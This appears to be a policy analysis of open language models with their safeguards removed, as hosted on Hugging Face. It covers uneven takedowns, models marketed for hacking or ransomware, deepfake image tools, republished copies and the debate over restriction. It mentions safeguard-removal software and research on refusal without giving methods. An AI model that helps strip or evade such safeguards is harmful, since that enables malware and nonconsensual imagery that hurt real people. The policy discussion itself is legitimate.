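None of these rules stops an ordinary adult from downloading an altered language model and writing stories with it. In practice, access depends on what hosting platforms choose to offer. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. The 6,500 or so openly labelled as lacking safeguards in July were therefore only about 0.2 per cent of the total.

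Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service. ConductAtlas also reports that the company may remove material case by case without publishing its criteria. But a model whose safeguards have been removed isn't necessarily designed for any of the prohibited purposes, because it could help a novelist write a murder scene as well as help a hacker write malicious code.

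Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven, even when publishers advertise a prohibited purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking in early October. A month later, the same publisher still offered other unrestricted models on the site, including another altered GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. A different publisher's version was also still available, although its creators claimed to have tested it by making working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and left the others.

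The record on sexual images is similar. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face built explicitly to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the platform's own policy. In July 2026 a European watchdog tested nine of the site's most popular image tools, and seven would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation. The EU's ban had not yet taken effect at the time of these findings, so enforcement may improve.

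A stricter host could easily search for models with words such as "uncensored" in their names. Publishers would probably switch to less obvious names, and the host would then have to test how each model behaves. But casual users would also have more trouble finding the renamed models, so a crude rule against such names could still reduce the number of casual users.

### What Nvidia's purchase could change

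In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so any change in hosting policy under its ownership would come after that. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models "from every model builder" and says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement doesn't mention models with safeguards removed.

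Nvidia benefits when more people download open models, because it sells many of the chips used to run them. But its size makes it a more attractive target for regulators and lawsuits than a start-up, and it may not want its name attached to a model advertised for writing ransomware.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials are concerned about competition, not safety. But a platform with that much control over distribution could restrict altered models more effectively than many small hosts could. It could also restrict Nvidia's rivals or publishers it disliked.

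### Copies that outlast a removal

Removing a model from one account often leaves copies elsewhere. 10a Labs found that other people republish each altered model in compressed form an average of 2.4 times, under separate accounts and sometimes on separate platforms. One account that published 936 of these compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

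Users can also organise to save models before a ban takes effect. In May 2025 Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors rather than a new law. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* recounts how Civitai users downloaded many of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. NPR reports that Weidmann is already working to keep his software for removing safeguards available if platforms take down altered models.

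A host might achieve more by acting against the few accounts that do most of the republishing. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Others could replace them, though perhaps not quickly, because the largest runs a partly automated service and takes requests. 10a Labs also warns that companies and hobbyists rely on the same supply, so cutting it off would affect them whatever their intentions.

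Old copies also become much less useful as models improve. If every host stopped offering altered models today, the copies people already have would be well behind the best open-weight models in a year. That would matter little to someone writing scam emails, but a lot to a hacker who wants the newest capabilities. Hackers could still download a new standard model and remove its safeguards themselves, unless developers also stopped publishing weights or found safeguards that users couldn't remove.

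### The case for and against restriction

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter models themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is still a long way from offering finished models to everyone. The Grok episode supports him, since it suggests that a small obstacle can stop casual offenders even if it barely delays professionals.

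Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the possible benefits of altered models don't outweigh the risks, since nobody can take a model back after its release. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports her view and Weidmann's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann gives no figures, and publishers' descriptions of their models suggest that sexual fiction attracts more users than research does, though that demand may still be lawful.

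Critics of restriction argue that it deprives defenders of useful tools. Woodward himself agrees that unrestricted models help security staff investigate flaws, and Help Net Security reports that Nvidia and other technology companies have formed an alliance to promote open models in cybersecurity. But this argument applies mainly to restricting open-weight models in general. Hugging Face investigated its own break-in with a standard open-weight model, and vetted access gives some defenders a closed model with fewer refusals. Restricting only altered models would hinder defenders less, though it would still hurt those who need an altered model and can't pass the checks for vetted access.

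Restriction could also make downloading riskier for the lawful users who continue. A partner of Hugging Face scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A novelist who turned to an obscure site might lose that protection. The sites that offer altered models are mainstream, although an American congressman who saw a demonstration of such models in April said they were available on "kind of the black market". A broad ban could create a real black market, with the same scams that already trouble buyers of criminal AI services.

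The objection about power is strongest when a restriction covers everyone except companies and governments. Restricting only what hosts distribute is milder, since people could still alter a model themselves, but it would favour those with the skill to do so. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how models represent refusal internally, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customise models without removing nearly all their limits.

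Such models would also make restrictions less of a burden on lawful users. An adult who could get a model that writes erotica but won't help with fraud would lose little if he could no longer get one that does both. If a government banned altered models before such alternatives existed, he would have to give up a lawful use or break the law to continue it.
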